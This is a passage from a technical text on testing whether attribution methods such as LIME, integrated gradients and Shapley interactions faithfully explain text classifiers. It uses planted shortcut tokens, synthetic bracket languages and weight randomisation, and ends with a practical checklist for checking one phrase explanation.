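### Planting rules in the training data

Researchers can avoid the question of what the model uses by teaching it a known rule. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added artificial tokens to reviews and set the labels by one of three rules:

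- *Single token.* One token means negative and another means positive.
- *Token in context.* The same tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- *Ordered pair.* Two tokens occur together, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The altered reviews made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary reviews without changing the label, so that a single token would not be informative. Models trained on the altered datasets were at least 99.7% accurate on test reviews that followed the rule, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. This is good evidence that the planted tokens determined the predictions.

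The table shows each method's precision on SST-2, measured as the share of planted tokens that rank at the top. The top is the highest-ranked word for the first rule and the two highest-ranked words for the others.

| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
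| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient is almost perfect on BERT but finds only about half of the tokens in the LSTM's two-token rules. Gradient times input does much better on the LSTM than on BERT. A method that passes this test on one network therefore still needs testing on another, and success with one-word rules is weak evidence of success with rules that combine words. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

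The results also support the concern about unnatural inputs. On BERT's token-in-context rule, LIME's precision was 0.88 when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token and 0.62 when it used BERT's mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because the classifier had seen the "unknown word" token, but not the mask token, during its training on reviews.

Bastings and colleagues did not test phrase scores, and even a precision of 1 does not show that a method detects two tokens working together. One could adapt the ordered-pair rule to test phrase scores by placing the two tokens next to each other. A good phrase score should then be large for the pair, change sign when the order is reversed, and be near zero for either token alone.

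### Synthetic languages with known interactions

Jumelet and Zuidema tested interactions directly by training small LSTMs to distinguish well-formed strings of round and square brackets from strings with one wrong bracket. Each network reached 100% accuracy, which requires matching every opening bracket with its partner, so a faithful method should find the strongest interactions between partners. In the table, 1 means the method always does this, and random scores would give about 0.5.

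| Method | Replaced with zeros | Replaced with the other bracket type | Replaced with fitting samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion of both brackets | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |

For the top three methods, the choice of replacement matters far more than the choice of formula. The Shapley methods do little better than chance when the replacements are zeros, but are almost perfect with good replacements. Archipelago does badly here, although it was perfect on the artificial functions its creators designed. In a simpler language, where the first two symbols must be identical, Archipelago scored 0.24 with replacements from well-formed strings and 1.00 with replacements from faulty ones.

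The best replacement for brackets may not be the best for English. Jumelet and Zuidema also explained a RoBERTa model that judges whether sentences are grammatical, and compared its interactions with parse trees. This time, zeros did better than randomly sampled words for all three top methods in the table. However, nobody knows whether RoBERTa's interactions should follow a parse tree, so this comparison has no known correct answer.

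Jumelet and Zuidema did not test CD, so the arithmetic tasks by Arras and colleagues are still the closest substitute for CD on LSTMs.

### Randomising the weights

A much simpler test is to randomise the classifier's weights and compute the phrase scores again. If the scores barely change, they depend little on what the network learned. The SST labels would fail this test because they are the same for the trained and randomised networks.

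Passing this test proves little for direct feed and occlusion, because they use the network's outputs, so their scores will almost always change when the weights do. The test is more useful for methods that read a network's internals or rely on an outside language model or parser. It differs from the user studies with shuffled weights, which measured whether people could identify the better classifier.

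### When methods disagree

Even established attribution methods often disagree. Bastings and colleagues show an SST-2 sentence in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from gradient length, the lowest from LIME and gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements.

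Methods can disagree harmlessly because they measure different things. Disagreement shows that at least one method is wrong only when the methods estimate the same quantity.

The size and sign of a score also need separate tests. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. With a linear classifier, the correlation was 0.26 for size but −0.05 for direction. These features are not words, but phrase scores could have the same problem, and a wrong sign would reverse the explanation.

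The same attribution method can give different explanations after a classifier is retrained. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compares explanations from separate training runs on the same data. The classifiers agreed on the vast majority of inputs, but their attributions generally agreed poorly. Phrase scores should therefore be reported with the exact trained model they describe. Attributions may be more stable for text classifiers than for speech classifiers, and one way to check is to train a second copy of the classifier and compare its attributions with the first's.

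### Checking one phrase explanation

The following checks take a few dozen classifier runs for a sentence of about 20 words:

1. Write down the question, such as "Would the label change without this phrase?", and choose the score that answers it.
2. Run the classifier on the full text, the text without the phrase, the phrase alone and an empty text. This gives the occlusion score, the direct-feed score and the interaction. If CD gives a positive score to a phrase that the network treats as negative on its own, that counts against the CD score.
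3. Repeat these runs with another way of removing words, such as the "unknown word" token instead of deletion. A change of sign counts against the explanation.
4. Remove every other run of words of the same length. If many of these removals change the output as much, the phrase is not especially important.
5. Replace the phrase with a natural alternative, and predict the direction of the change beforehand. If "not" reverses what follows it, changing "not very good" to "not very bad" should raise the positive score. A fall counts against that explanation.
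6. If the method reads the network's internals, score the phrase again in a copy with randomised weights, along with the other phrases in the sentence. Discard the explanation if the scores are almost the same.

If two methods disagree, the analyst should first check whether they measure the same thing. Occlusion and direct feed do not, so both scores can be reported, each with a label. If the methods do measure the same thing, the score closer to the measured change in output is preferable, and a sampling method such as SOC should be rerun with more samples. If the sign of the score still depends on how the words are removed, the analyst should report the range of scores and make no claim about which class the phrase supports.
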